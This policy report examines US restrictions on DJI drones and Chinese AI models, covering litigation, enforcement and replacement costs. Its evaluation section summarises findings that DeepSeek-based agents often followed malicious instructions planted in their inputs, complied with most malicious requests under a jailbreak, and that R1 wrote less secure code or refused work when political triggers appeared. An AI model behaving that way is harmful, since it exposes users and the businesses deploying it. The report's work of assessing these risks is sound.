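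DJI won on the fourth, the claim that it contributes to China's defence industrial base. The Pentagon's report has a section on this, but the department blacked out everything below the heading in the public version. Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that Friedman never read the classified version and pieced together a justification from other parts of the report and the government's court filings. Judge Bradley Garcia wrote for the appeals court that there was "no publicly stated rationale", and that courts must judge an agency's decision on the reasons the agency itself gave.

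A DJI spokesperson described this as a finding that the public record held too little evidence. That is true of one element of the designation, but the court did not find that the Pentagon lacked evidence. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* that Friedman may now read the classified record and uphold the designation on that basis. If he does, DJI could lose the case without learning the reasons.

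DJI remains on the list. The Pentagon named the company again in June 2026, citing additional reasons that the appeals court did not assess, so overturning the older designation might change little. No new ruling from Friedman was publicly known by early December.

### DJI's case against the FCC

DJI has two pending challenges to the Covered List. On January 21, 2026, it asked the FCC to reconsider. On February 20, it filed its *Petition for Review of a Ruling of the Federal Communications Commission* (2026) in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the agency exceeded its authority, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process.

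The FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) replies that the case is premature on two grounds. First, a company that has asked an agency to reconsider a decision can't challenge that decision in court until the agency answers. Second, FCC staff made this decision, and the law allows appeals only from rulings by the commissioners. The motion cites a Supreme Court ruling on the first ground and several appeals court decisions on the second, so the government has a strong position.

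DJI responded that the FCC has no deadline for deciding on the request, so the agency could keep the ban in force and out of court indefinitely. The company said it stood to lose about $1.5 billion in 2026, roughly $700 million of it from 14 existing products whose approvals the FCC had set aside and the rest from 25 new products it could not launch. Nine of the 14 existing products were not drones. DJI asked the judges to pause the case for six months instead of dismissing it, which, as DroneXL noted, would mean a status report in November.

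DJI also objects that FCC Chairman Brendan Carr appears to have appointed, without a vote of the full commission, the head of the bureau that issued the listing. Autel appealed to the commissioners, which is the slower route that the government's lawyers recommend. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* notes that the commissioners do not have to act on such an appeal by any particular date.

DroneXL's *DJI Sets Up At Booth 903* reported in September 2026 that the Ninth Circuit case was still open. By early December, no ruling on the motion to dismiss was publicly known. So almost a year after the listing, no court had considered whether the evidence justified it.

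### What DeepSeek's service does with data

The evidence that user data goes to China is much stronger for DeepSeek's own service than for DJI's drones. None of the testers in the table reported that DJI had sent photographs or flight logs to China. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data there.

Security researchers found further problems within weeks of the DeepSeek app's rise in early 2025. The firm Wiz discovered a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. NowSecure, which tests mobile apps, found that the iPhone version sent some device and registration data without encryption and had switched off an Apple protection meant to prevent this. Feroot Security found code on the web login page that could send information to China Mobile, a state-owned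 operator that the FCC had barred from the American market. Researchers who tested logins from North America did not see the transfer.

Carelessness could explain the open database and the missing encryption, and many young apps have similar faults. A user whose chats leak is no better off if carelessness was the cause. But these findings cover one company's service at one time.

### What evaluators found in the models

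The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models in September 2025. Its staff downloaded the weights and compared the models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they read. The login-theft tests that Christakis cites come from the same evaluation.

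CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. One DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones.

CAISI tested the weights themselves, so hosting the model in Virginia would not remove these large gaps. The comparison is imperfect because customers can reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through their makers' services, which may add protections, while a company that downloads DeepSeek can add its own. CAISI also belongs to a department whose leaders presented the results as proof of American superiority. Neither point comes close to explaining a twelvefold difference, but the tests give little evidence of how a carefully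 protected deployment would perform, and Chinese developers have released many newer models since.

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether political content affects the code a model writes. Its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights, so that filters on DeepSeek's own service could not distort the results. They gave it coding tasks with irrelevant details added, such as the customer's location or religion. They sent more than 30,000 prompts to each model they tested.

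R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt had no politically sensitive details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after working out a full plan. Western models almost always complied.

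CrowdStrike thought R1's behavior was more likely a side effect of its training than deliberate sabotage by DeepSeek. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold official values, and a model trained to react badly to certain subjects may behave worse in other ways when they come up. The effect is real but limited, since R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time even without a trigger. For a business that never mentions subjects like Tibet, that baseline rate is the greater concern.

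The concern about hacking is different because it grows as the models improve. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, NIST identified Zhipu's latest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far. This is evidence of danger from people who download the model, and an equally capable American open-weight model would pose the same danger.

### Distillation

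The September 2026 advisory on distillation concerns theft more than users' safety. The House chairmen, who drew on the advisory, write that federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

Anthropic had reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the laboratories through IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

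Anthropic competes with these firms and has pushed for tighter controls on China, so it is not a neutral source, though the agencies' later accusation supports its claims. The alleged copying also varies widely in scale. A developer could probably use 150,000 exchanges to improve a model's particular skills, but could not have built DeepSeek's models from them. Even if every accusation is true, a copied model would not necessarily harm the company that uses it. Distillation is a reason to punish the developer, and a ban on using the model is only one way to do that.

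### Which risks remain when the weights run locally

The evidence on AI divides fairly clearly by who runs the model. In the table, "local" means the user or an independent American host controls the servers.

| Stated risk | DeepSeek's app or API | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain users' prompts | Present, since the company stores the data in China | Gone, unless other software sends the data out |
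| The developer changes the model or cuts off access | Present | Gone for existing copies, though later versions may not come |
| Planted text hijacks an agent | Present | Remains, and depends on the user's own safeguards |
| The model gives politically slanted answers or worse code | Present | Remains, though further training may reduce it |
| Criminals use the model for hacking | Present, but the company can close accounts | Remains, and nobody can close accounts |
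| The developer copied American models | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The first two risks, which resemble the case against DJI, are the ones that disappear. The middle two come from the quality of the model, and an American developer could release a model with the same faults. So a rule based on DeepSeek's servers in China would not address most of CAISI's findings, and there would be no reason to limit a rule based on those findings to Chinese models.

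### What the courts accepted in the Anthropic dispute

American judges have considered how far a developer's continuing influence over its AI model can count as a security risk, but the developer, Anthropic, was American. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in 2026. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

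On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In August a California court had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

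The majority's reasoning would apply easily to DeepSeek's hosted service, whose maker can change the model at any time and answers to a government that Washington considers an adversary. It also fits DJI's updates, but it fits a downloaded model much less well, because that model has no update channel. On this test alone, a Chinese model running on the Pentagon's own machines could look safer than an American model that its supplier keeps updating.

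The House chairmen respond that the influence comes from training, and that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. CrowdStrike's results give this view some support. But that influence is fixed once the developer publishes the weights, so evaluators can look for it, which they can't do with an update that nobody has written yet.

### How much proof the restrictions needed

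None of the American restrictions on drones depended on public proof that DJI had misused its access. The FCC maintains that it must act on whatever national-security officials report for the Covered List. The officials did not have to test a product or publish their evidence, and a finding that largely described what could happen was enough to keep new foreign drone models off the U.S. market.

The bans on official devices required even less evidence of the stated risks. Texas, New York and Virginia acted against DeepSeek about eight months before CAISI published its evaluation. Only the privacy regulators had to identify a breach before acting.

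Courts have set a low minimum standard for these decisions. An agency apparently has to give reasons that a judge can read, even if the public can't. In August 2026 a judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing the Chinese biotechnology company WuXi AppTec because the government lacked evidence for the decision, Godoy and Freifeld report. No more than about eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit faulted the reasoning in DJI's case but left the company on the list.

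The government already has better published evidence against Chinese AI models than it offered against DJI, particularly on agents that follow planted instructions. It could therefore easily write a finding like the one from December 2025. The new finding would be harder to defend for downloaded weights than for DeepSeek's app, and a judge who asked for the reasons would probably notice the difference.

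## How far a ban can be enforced on hardware and on files

Even a finding that stands up in court has no practical effect unless officials can keep the product from buyers. The FCC can do this because every new drone model needs an approval that it controls. Nobody has to approve an AI model before an American downloads it, so a government that wants to ban one has to work through the companies that distribute it, host it or build it into their products.

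### The gate for drones

A company that wants to sell a new drone model in the United States first has a recognised laboratory test its radio. The company sends the results to a private certification body and certifies that the product is not on the Covered List. The certification body grants the equipment authorization on the FCC's behalf. The approved model carries an identification number that anyone can look up in a public database.

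Drones are physical goods, so customs officers can inspect them at the border and retailers can check their FCC ID numbers. An importer who ignores the rule usually has a warehouse, a bank account and goods that the government can seize. The FCC therefore needs cooperation from manufacturers, laboratories, importers and shops, but not from the people who fly drones.

### How drones still get past it

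The FCC deliberately left the largest gap in the drone ban by letting older DJI models keep their approvals in December 2025. Its July 2026 proposal would take some of those models off sale but would not affect drones that people already own.

There appears to be no published figure for DJI's share of American flights since the listing. Researchers could repeat the sensor count that produced the 96% figure, but they would mostly be counting drones bought years earlier. Sales would show the effect sooner. DJI's estimate that it would lose about $1.5 billion in 2026 suggests that the listing is stopping new products, but DJI gave that estimate in a lawsuit where a large loss helped its case.

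A company can get a new product past a ban by rebranding it. In September 2025 the security researcher Konrad Iturbe described an automated system for detecting rebranded devices, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Iturbe found that devices from Cogito, one of the nine companies the FCC later named, used the same proprietary communication protocols as equipment that regulators had already flagged. Replacing the protocol that links a drone to its controller takes much more engineering than changing a logo. Others have compared Xtra's handheld cameras with DJI's Osmo line and reported references to DJI in the code of Xtra's companion software.

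The FCC proposed a sales ban ten months after Iturbe's report. In July 2026 it also proposed fining eight of the nine companies $25,000 each for not answering its letters, and it suspended the codes that all nine need for new approvals. The suspended codes probably matter more, because a $25,000 fine would hardly hurt a seller with steady sales.

Odyssey Robot got its approvals by claiming that its drone was American. The company, registered in Delaware in January 2025, appeared to have no website. In early 2026 it certified that it had designed and manufactured the drone in California and that another firm, eTak Worldwide, had assembled it in Texas. On June 5 Iturbe pointed out that Odyssey's test report, already in the FCC's files, came from a laboratory in Shenzhen. The drone's radio signature also matched that of a product called the VooMax Breeze.

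The FCC wrote to both companies five days later. eTak replied that it had no relationship with Odyssey and had only refurbished and recycled devices at its Texas site during that period. Odyssey never answered. On August 11 the FCC revoked its approvals for the drone and the remote controller, the first time it had done so over a false claim of American production. It acted fairly quickly, 67 days after Iturbe's report, but the approvals had been in force for about half a year and an outsider had to find the problem.

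Test reports can be false too. In July the FCC moved against Shenzhen STS, a laboratory whose name appears on about 4,100 applications. The agency found at least 40 reports with duplicated or falsified data, and the laboratory admitted submitting falsified reports. The products included smartphones, tablets and car diagnostic tools. No drones are known to be among them, but drone approvals depend on the same kind of paperwork.

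These evasions look small compared with the legal trade in older models. The FCC noted that none of the nine companies appears in major market rankings, though XAG has a real presence in farm drones. Selling drones in large numbers requires dealers, advertising and a product that connects to an app, all of which attract attention. Companies can evade the controls, but the controls probably stop anyone from replacing DJI's lost sales under another name without being noticed.

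### A model file at the same gates

Chinese developers release models by uploading the weights to a public repository, usually Hugging Face. American engineers can download them without filing an application, declaring an import or paying the developer. IANS reports that the House committees therefore found that spending figures are a poor guide to how widely companies use these models.

The engineer can then train the model further on the company's own data (fine-tuning), round its numbers so that it fits on smaller machines (quantising), or combine its weights with those of another model (merging). The company can give the result any name and put it inside a product that it sells to other firms, which may build their own products on top of it. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter against a ban, says that modified versions are "difficult to trace or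 reverse".

Download counts are the closest thing to an import record, but they are a poor measure of use. The House chairmen report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the preceding year. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives the same figure, but it also estimates that about half of all downloads are of models from individuals or groups with no clear home country. If both percentages described all downloads, models from every other country, including the United States, would account for only about 9%. The 41% therefore probably covers only models with a known home country, or the two figures cover different periods.

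Small, older models also dominate download counts. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and that none of the 25 most downloaded models was released in 2026. Download counts can also misrepresent use, because a company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file every day.

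The growth in use of Chinese open models is clearer than the current level of use. Lambert and Brand (2026) compared downloads of about 1,500 leading open models, and the models others had built on them, for *The ATOM Report*. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. RedMonk's *Open Weight Models* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% by about August 2026. That is a very large change, but on one platform whose price-conscious customers are not typical.

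### How an outsider traced Composer 2

In March 2026 Anysphere released Composer 2, the main in-house model in its coding tool Cursor, without saying that the model was based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program on Fynn's own computer that displayed each outgoing request. One request contained the model's internal name, which included "kimi-k2p5" and "rl", short for reinforcement learning.

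Cursor quickly blocked this kind of inspection, as it already had for its previous model, Composer 1.5. If the engineers had done so from the start or chosen a less revealing internal name, Fynn would have found nothing that way. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that the company should have disclosed the base model.

BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi*, a secondary account, reports that Moonshot's staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model processes, and found it identical to Kimi's. A tokenizer is a more durable trace than a name, because a developer can rename a model in seconds but usually has to retrain at least part of it to change the tokenizer. A matching tokenizer doesn't prove that Composer 2 uses Kimi's weights, because developers can share a tokenizer without sharing weights.

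Outsiders uncovered the origins of both Odyssey's drone and Composer 2. Odyssey had made false statements to a regulator, which gave the FCC grounds to revoke its approvals. Anysphere had not needed to make any statement to the government about Composer 2, so there was no approval to revoke. The company faced a week of embarrassment but kept selling the product.

Whether Cursor's Composer 2 counts as a Chinese model depends on the definition. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing work behind the final model went into its Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). A January 2025 Commerce Department rule on AI exports, since dropped, would have taken some account of that added training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains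 that the rule exempted open-weight models, but not a closed model built from one if its maker had added enough training. The added work had to exceed 25% of the total or 2.5 × 10^25 operations, whichever was higher. Cursor's share is well above 25%, but the percentages don't show whether its training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

Under Section 1651, the Senate's proposal for the Pentagon, Composer 2 would probably count as a derivative of Moonshot's model no matter how much training Cursor added. That suits a government worried about hidden behaviour, since further training may not remove it. An American company also couldn't avoid the ban by training a covered model further.

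### Points a government can control

A ban is easiest to enforce against a Chinese developer's own app, because most Americans get their phone software from Apple's and Google's stores, and both companies are cautious about legal risk. When a federal law against TikTok took effect in January 2025, they removed the app from their American stores. They kept it out for almost four weeks, although President Trump had ordered officials not to enforce the law. People who already had TikTok on their phones could still use it.

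Determined users can get around a block of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that an individual or a small company could still reach DeepSeek through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country. Missing apps and blocked payments would still deter many people. Payment controls do little against a free chatbot, but they should work best against businesses that use a Chinese API, because those businesses pay by card or invoice and keep records that an auditor can read.

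American cloud companies are another place where a ban could be enforced effectively. There are only a few large ones, and they publicly list the models they offer, so officials could check compliance from those lists. Few customers could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, and Tom's Hardware reports that self-hosting generally pays only for organisations with heavy, sustained use.

A ban on offering Chinese models would still not stop a customer from renting bare servers and loading the weights itself. The cloud provider would then know who the customer was, but not necessarily which model was running. A company could also host the model through a foreign subsidiary, though Tom's Hardware expects that to run into cloud providers' identity checks and the overseas reach of American export law.

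Anthropic switched off two of its models for everyone after a June 2026 Commerce Department order, which shows how fast a government can act against a hosted model. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that Commerce exceeded its authority. The law firm warns that if the department can treat remote access as an export, it could extend its authority to much of the cloud industry. That power would mainly restrict foreigners' use of American models, so it would give Commerce little control over Americans' use of Chinese ones.

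Regulators can reach Hugging Face through its American operations. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the site's repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads, so removing a fairly small number of popular models would affect most of the traffic. But copies of popular models also circulate on file-sharing networks, and Alibaba runs its own repository, ModelScope, outside American control. A takedown would therefore make models harder for casual users to get but would barely slow a skilled engineer. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a milder step, in which the Commerce Department would designate repositories as part of the technology supply chain and require provenance documents and automatic scans for known signs of tampering.

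Government contracts give officials more ways to detect cheating. A contractor has to agree to the rules before it gets paid, and a company that lies to collect federal money can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. Employees who report the fraud can receive a share of what the government recovers. This gives an engineer who knows that an assistant sold as proprietary is really Qwen a financial reason to report it, and such reports are probably a better way to detect violations than any technical test.

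Large private companies also tend to police themselves. DoorDash told the House investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, Bot Mutiny reports, so it already had much of the record it would need to obey a ban. However, its count left out families that had cost less than $5,000 to run. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* describes a model's provenance as an emerging issue in due diligence and in lawsuits, where opposing lawyers can demand records. A firm with shareholders, insurers and a legal department may drop a Chinese model because of uncertainty alone, while a five-person start-up may not even keep a list of the models it uses.

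### What the law allows

The Commerce Department's supply-chain authority is the broadest existing power over private use. It covers the "installation, dealing in, or use" of foreign-adversary technology (15 C.F.R. § 791.1), so as written it could apply to a bank running DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. But when Commerce acted against Kaspersky, it stopped sales and updates without penalising people who kept the software.

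The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries in an emergency, but it exempts the import and export of informational materials, such as publications, films and recordings, in any format. This exemption helped defeat the 2020 restrictions on TikTok, and Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, expects it to be a serious obstacle to any attempt to ban a free model file under the act.

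Commerce's supply-chain power also relies on the emergency act, so its rules could face the same objection. No appeals court settled the point in the TikTok litigation. President Biden rescinded the orders against TikTok and WeChat in 2021 and told Commerce to assess apps by set criteria instead, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Rescinds TikTok and WeChat Prohibitions* explains. Those criteria concern software that handles data over the internet, which describes DeepSeek's app well but not a weights file that doesn't connect to the internet. A court would also have to decide whether billions of numbers that no person can read are "information" as Congress meant the word.

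The First Amendment may also limit a ban on publishing model weights. In the 1990s, when the US government controlled the export of encryption, programmers argued that publishing source code was a form of speech, and in 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects it. Unlike weights, source code is written partly for people to read, which is a reason to treat the two differently. Vagle considers it an open question whether the protection covers weights. If courts did extend it to them, a rule requiring the government's permission before publication would be particularly hard to defend, because judges presume such prior restraints to be unconstitutional.

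Foreign companies operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so Moonshot and DeepSeek could not easily bring this claim, but their American users could. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court found that the law burdened Americans' right to receive the material. An American researcher who wants to study a Chinese model has at least an arguable claim of the same kind.

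Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so Commerce would have to persuade a judge that its powers cover published weights.

### What the 2025 TikTok ruling settled

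Congress can avoid the emergency act's exemption by passing a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. That law barred app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or maintaining the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They applied a moderately demanding test because they found that the government's interest in protecting data did not depend on what anyone said on TikTok. They accepted that China might use the app to gather information on about 170 million Americans and that forcing a sale was a reasonable response. They did not decide whether fear of Chinese propaganda alone could have justified the law, and they stressed that their decision was narrow.

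The ruling would help Congress defend a law against DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. It would help much less with a ban on downloaded weights, because a model running on an American company's server sends no data to its developer. The government would need another reason, and some of the obvious ones concern content, such as several House complaints about the political assumptions built into Chinese models. If officials banned a model for repeating Beijing's views, a court would probably apply its strictest test. A ban based on insecure code or weak resistance to planted instructions would be easier to defend, although a judge might ask why it didn't cover American models with the same flaws.

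Apart from ByteDance's own products, the TikTok law applies only to apps on which users share content with one another, so it doesn't cover most chatbots. Alston & Bird's *DeepSeek Grabs Headlines, but Could It Be Unlawful by April* suggested in early 2025 that the law might apply if a large Chinese social media company had helped create or operate DeepSeek. The law firm also cited Justice Department rules on sending Americans' data to Chinese companies. Those rules could complicate a business's use of the hosted service, but they don't apply when no data leaves the business.

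A ban also depends on the government's willingness to enforce it. After the Court upheld the law, Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration arranged a sale.

### Why the Entity List bears on exports more than downloads

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed organisation, so it does not cover a company downloading weights that the organisation has published. The export rules also exempt anything already public, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that this includes every open-weight model.

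An American firm might still need a licence to send a listed laboratory unpublished technical information, such as a detailed account of how the firm improved the laboratory's model. This requirement and the loss of American chips could slow the laboratory's later releases, but Commerce can't use the list to withdraw models already published.

Treasury sanctions would go further because they forbid most dealings with the target, but they usually rely on the same emergency act and are subject to its exemption. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction certain self-running programs of the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash because nobody owned or controlled them. The case is less clear for published weights because the developer usually keeps the copyright and sets licence terms. Still, the decision suggests that courts may treat software that a foreign company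 can no longer control as separate from the company.

### What provenance rules could detect

The House chairmen want an AI bill of materials. An industry analyst quoted by longform.social argues that it should record where the base model came from, how others altered it, which data they used and where it runs. The analyst adds that companies would have to keep updating it, because they can replace the model inside a working product without making a new purchase. A buyer who checked the list only when signing the contract could miss a later change of model.

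Such a list would help most with honest mistakes. Many companies probably use Chinese models without knowing it because their suppliers never told them. If every supplier had to declare its base model, an electricity utility could ask which model a product uses and rely on the answer. A false declaration would also give the government grounds for punishment, as the false certification did with Odyssey.

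Technical checks can support the paperwork when an inspector has the model file. An unaltered copy of a published model is easy to recognise because its digital fingerprint matches the original's. Changing a single number in the file breaks the match, but a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's, so an inspector with both sets can compare them. Identifying a model is much harder when the inspector, like Fynn, can only send questions to a finished product. The tokenizer and odd habits in the model's answers offer clues, but a careful company can hide many of them.

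Distillation leaves the least evidence, because a model trained on a Chinese model's answers contains none of that model's weights for an inspector to compare. Proving a breach of Section 1651 would require the training records. A developer may also collect text written by Chinese models by accident, since it is now spread across the internet.

### Which bans are enforceable, and against whom

Officials could probably end most open commercial use of Chinese models in the United States by regulating a limited number of companies, if the courts let them, but they could not end private use. The judgments below assume that officials try to enforce each rule.

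| Form of ban | Who would have to act | How officials could check | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foreign drone models | Makers, importers and shops | FCC approvals, customs and product tests | Strong, with small leaks through rebranding and false claims |
| Models on government devices | Agencies | Managed devices and network records | Strong, except where a supplier hides the model |
| Models in federal contract work | Contractors and their suppliers | Signed declarations, audits and whistleblowers | Fairly strong, but weaker further down the supply chain |
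| Chinese-run apps and APIs | App stores and payment companies | Store listings and payment records | Strong against most users, weak against anyone with a VPN |
| Chinese models offered by American clouds | A few large providers | Public catalogues | Strong for very large models, weak for small ones |
| Any use by private companies | Every business | Disclosure rules, audits and staff reports | Large companies mostly comply; small ones are hard to check |
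| Downloads by individuals | Everyone | No practical method | Weak, and the hardest to defend in court |

How far a ban can be enforced depends more on a model's size than on its country of origin. A ban on cloud hosting could put a model like Kimi K3 out of reach for most American businesses within weeks, but it would not stop people from running a model with under 1 billion parameters on an ordinary laptop. Regulators would have the most control over the newest and most capable systems, which are also the ones that worry them most.

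A ban would mainly burden companies with lawyers, contracts and reputations to protect. Airbnb and DoorDash answered the House committees' questions and would probably comply. A criminal who downloaded the same weights would not, and no app store, cloud catalogue or bill of materials would show what was running on the criminal's own machine.

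## What it costs to replace the banned technology

Agencies and companies that replace a banned product pay for the new one and for the staff time to install and test it, and they lose anything the old product did that the new one can't. American agencies have been replacing banned drones since 2019, and small telephone carriers have spent several years replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. There is less evidence on the cost of replacing AI models, and it consists mostly of published prices and what a few companies have told investigators or reporters.

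### Florida's grounded fleets

Florida's April 2023 rule made police forces and fire services give up their Chinese drones, and the legislature provided about $25 million to replace them. Critics often compare that sum with an estimate by Tom Wright, a Republican state senator, who said agencies would have to discard "nearly $200 million worth of DJI drones" (DroneXL, *The Florida Drone Ban*, 2023). An earlier DroneXL article (2023) reported that Wright expected the replacements to cost twice as much because American makers had raised their prices. In 2025, DroneXL was still using the $200 million estimate to argue that the state had covered only 12.5% of what its agencies lost.

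Wright's estimate of $200 million is almost certainly far too high. According to DroneXL's report of April 2023, Broward County's sheriff grounded 63 drones that had cost $300,000, and Miami-Dade's police and fire services grounded 41 that had cost a little over $200,000. Both fleets averaged just under $5,000 a drone. At that price, $200 million would have bought about 40,000 drones, but DroneXL's *Florida's Costly Transition to American-Made Drones* (2023) put the number to be replaced at just over 500. Even if that count missed most of the state's drones, agencies had probably spent millions of dollars on them, or perhaps the low tens of millions.

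The state's grant rules are a better guide to the cost of replacement. Florida offers first responders up to $25,000 to buy a compliant drone for each old one they hand in, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Office of Criminal Justice Grants* page. Miami-Dade County's *Resolution No. R-1065-24* shows that the county's fire service applied for up to $50,000 to replace two drones. If the state spends the whole $25 million on these terms, it will pay for at least 1,000 drones. The $25,000 limit is about five times what the two counties had paid per drone, although some agencies have probably used the money to buy a better aircraft than the one they handed in.

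Florida agencies had to stop flying Chinese drones in 2023, but the state was still taking applications for replacement money in the summer of 2025. Applicants had claimed all of it by October 15 that year, according to the Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Criminal Justice Grants* page. The state paid only for drones that still worked and had not reached the end of their service lives, so an agency whose grounded drone had worn out in the meantime got nothing for it.

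North Dakota has also set aside $9 million to replace every non-compliant drone its agencies use, according to North Dakota State University's *Ban on Use of DJI, Autel and Other Covered Foreign Drones*.

### What approved drones cost

The best official prices come from the Interior Department, which grounded its drones in October 2019. *Federal Lands* (2024), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that Interior paid an average of about $2,600 per drone in fiscal years 2017 to 2020 and more than $15,000 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation.

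That comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Interior bought very few drones after the grounding, and some may have been larger or better equipped than the old ones. GAO also gives a closer comparison of drones that drop small incendiary devices to start planned fires. A fully equipped one cost Interior about $52,000 in 2019, and a similar one cost about $86,000 in 2024. The newer drone still had one part that did not comply with the rules.

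| Buyer and product | Price before | Price of approved drones | Increase | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior, average drone | About $2,600 | $15,113 in 2023 | 5.8 times | Official, but the mix of drones may differ |
| Interior, fire-starting drone | About $52,000 | About $86,000 | 1.7 times | Official, similar equipment |
| NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency | | | 2 to 6 times | Official estimate |
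| Interior, small drones vetted by the Pentagon | | | 8 to 14 times | Internal memo of 2021, quoted by DroneXL |
| Two Florida counties | Just under $5,000 | Up to $25,000 | Up to 5 times | Trade-press prices and an official grant limit |

The price increase seems to be largest for small, simple drones, which DJI makes very cheaply. Much of the fire-starting drone's price probably comes from equipment that either aircraft would need.

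Approved drones also had practical problems. In early tests at Interior, propeller problems made some crash abruptly, although officials had identified more reliable models by early 2024. The Bureau of Land Management could not find an approved drone able to carry some of its specialised sensors. Interior had ordered 98 drones for fiscal year 2024, but only 46 had arrived by April. The National Park Service ordered fire drones that March and expected them in October, probably too late for that year's fires.

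### The work Interior stopped doing

GAO examined the four Interior bureaus that flew the most drones: the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the National Park Service and the US Geological Survey. Together they bought 692 drones in the three fiscal years before the grounding and 28 in the four years after it. Their flights fell from 8,741 in fiscal year 2019 to 2,392 in 2020. GAO cautions that other factors may have affected the numbers, and the pandemic probably did in 2020.

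Interior let the bureaus fly their old drones again in October 2022, but they still made only 3,655 flights in fiscal year 2023, 58% fewer than in 2019. Many of the drones were wearing out by then. Officials told GAO that Interior's drones typically last three to five years, and nearly all those in the four bureaus were at least five years old by 2024. Three of the bureaus had also lost qualified pilots because the department had allowed training flights only for emergency work.

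Many of the lost flights were scientific. The Fish and Wildlife Service had used drones in Wisconsin to monitor the plants that the endangered Karner blue butterfly depends on. During the grounding, two full-time employees did the job on foot for three months, and an official estimated that drones would have covered nine times the area. The service also stopped photographing buildings and levees before storms, which made later damage assessments less accurate and repairs slower and more expensive.

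Other work stopped altogether. The National Park Service could not survey the Kemp's ridley, the world's most endangered sea turtle, or the cliff dwellings at Mesa Verde. The Geological Survey cancelled a study of damage to a cliff at Harpers Ferry because only a drone could photograph all of it. Universities also lost projects because Interior barred its partners from flying non-compliant drones over its land. Researchers from the State University of New York, for instance, did not return to Isle Royale to count wolf pups.

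These accounts come from officials who wanted more drones, and some of the cancelled projects may have been marginal. But a budget that lists only the cost of new aircraft will understate the harm from the grounding, because it's hard to put a dollar value on several missing years of turtle counts.

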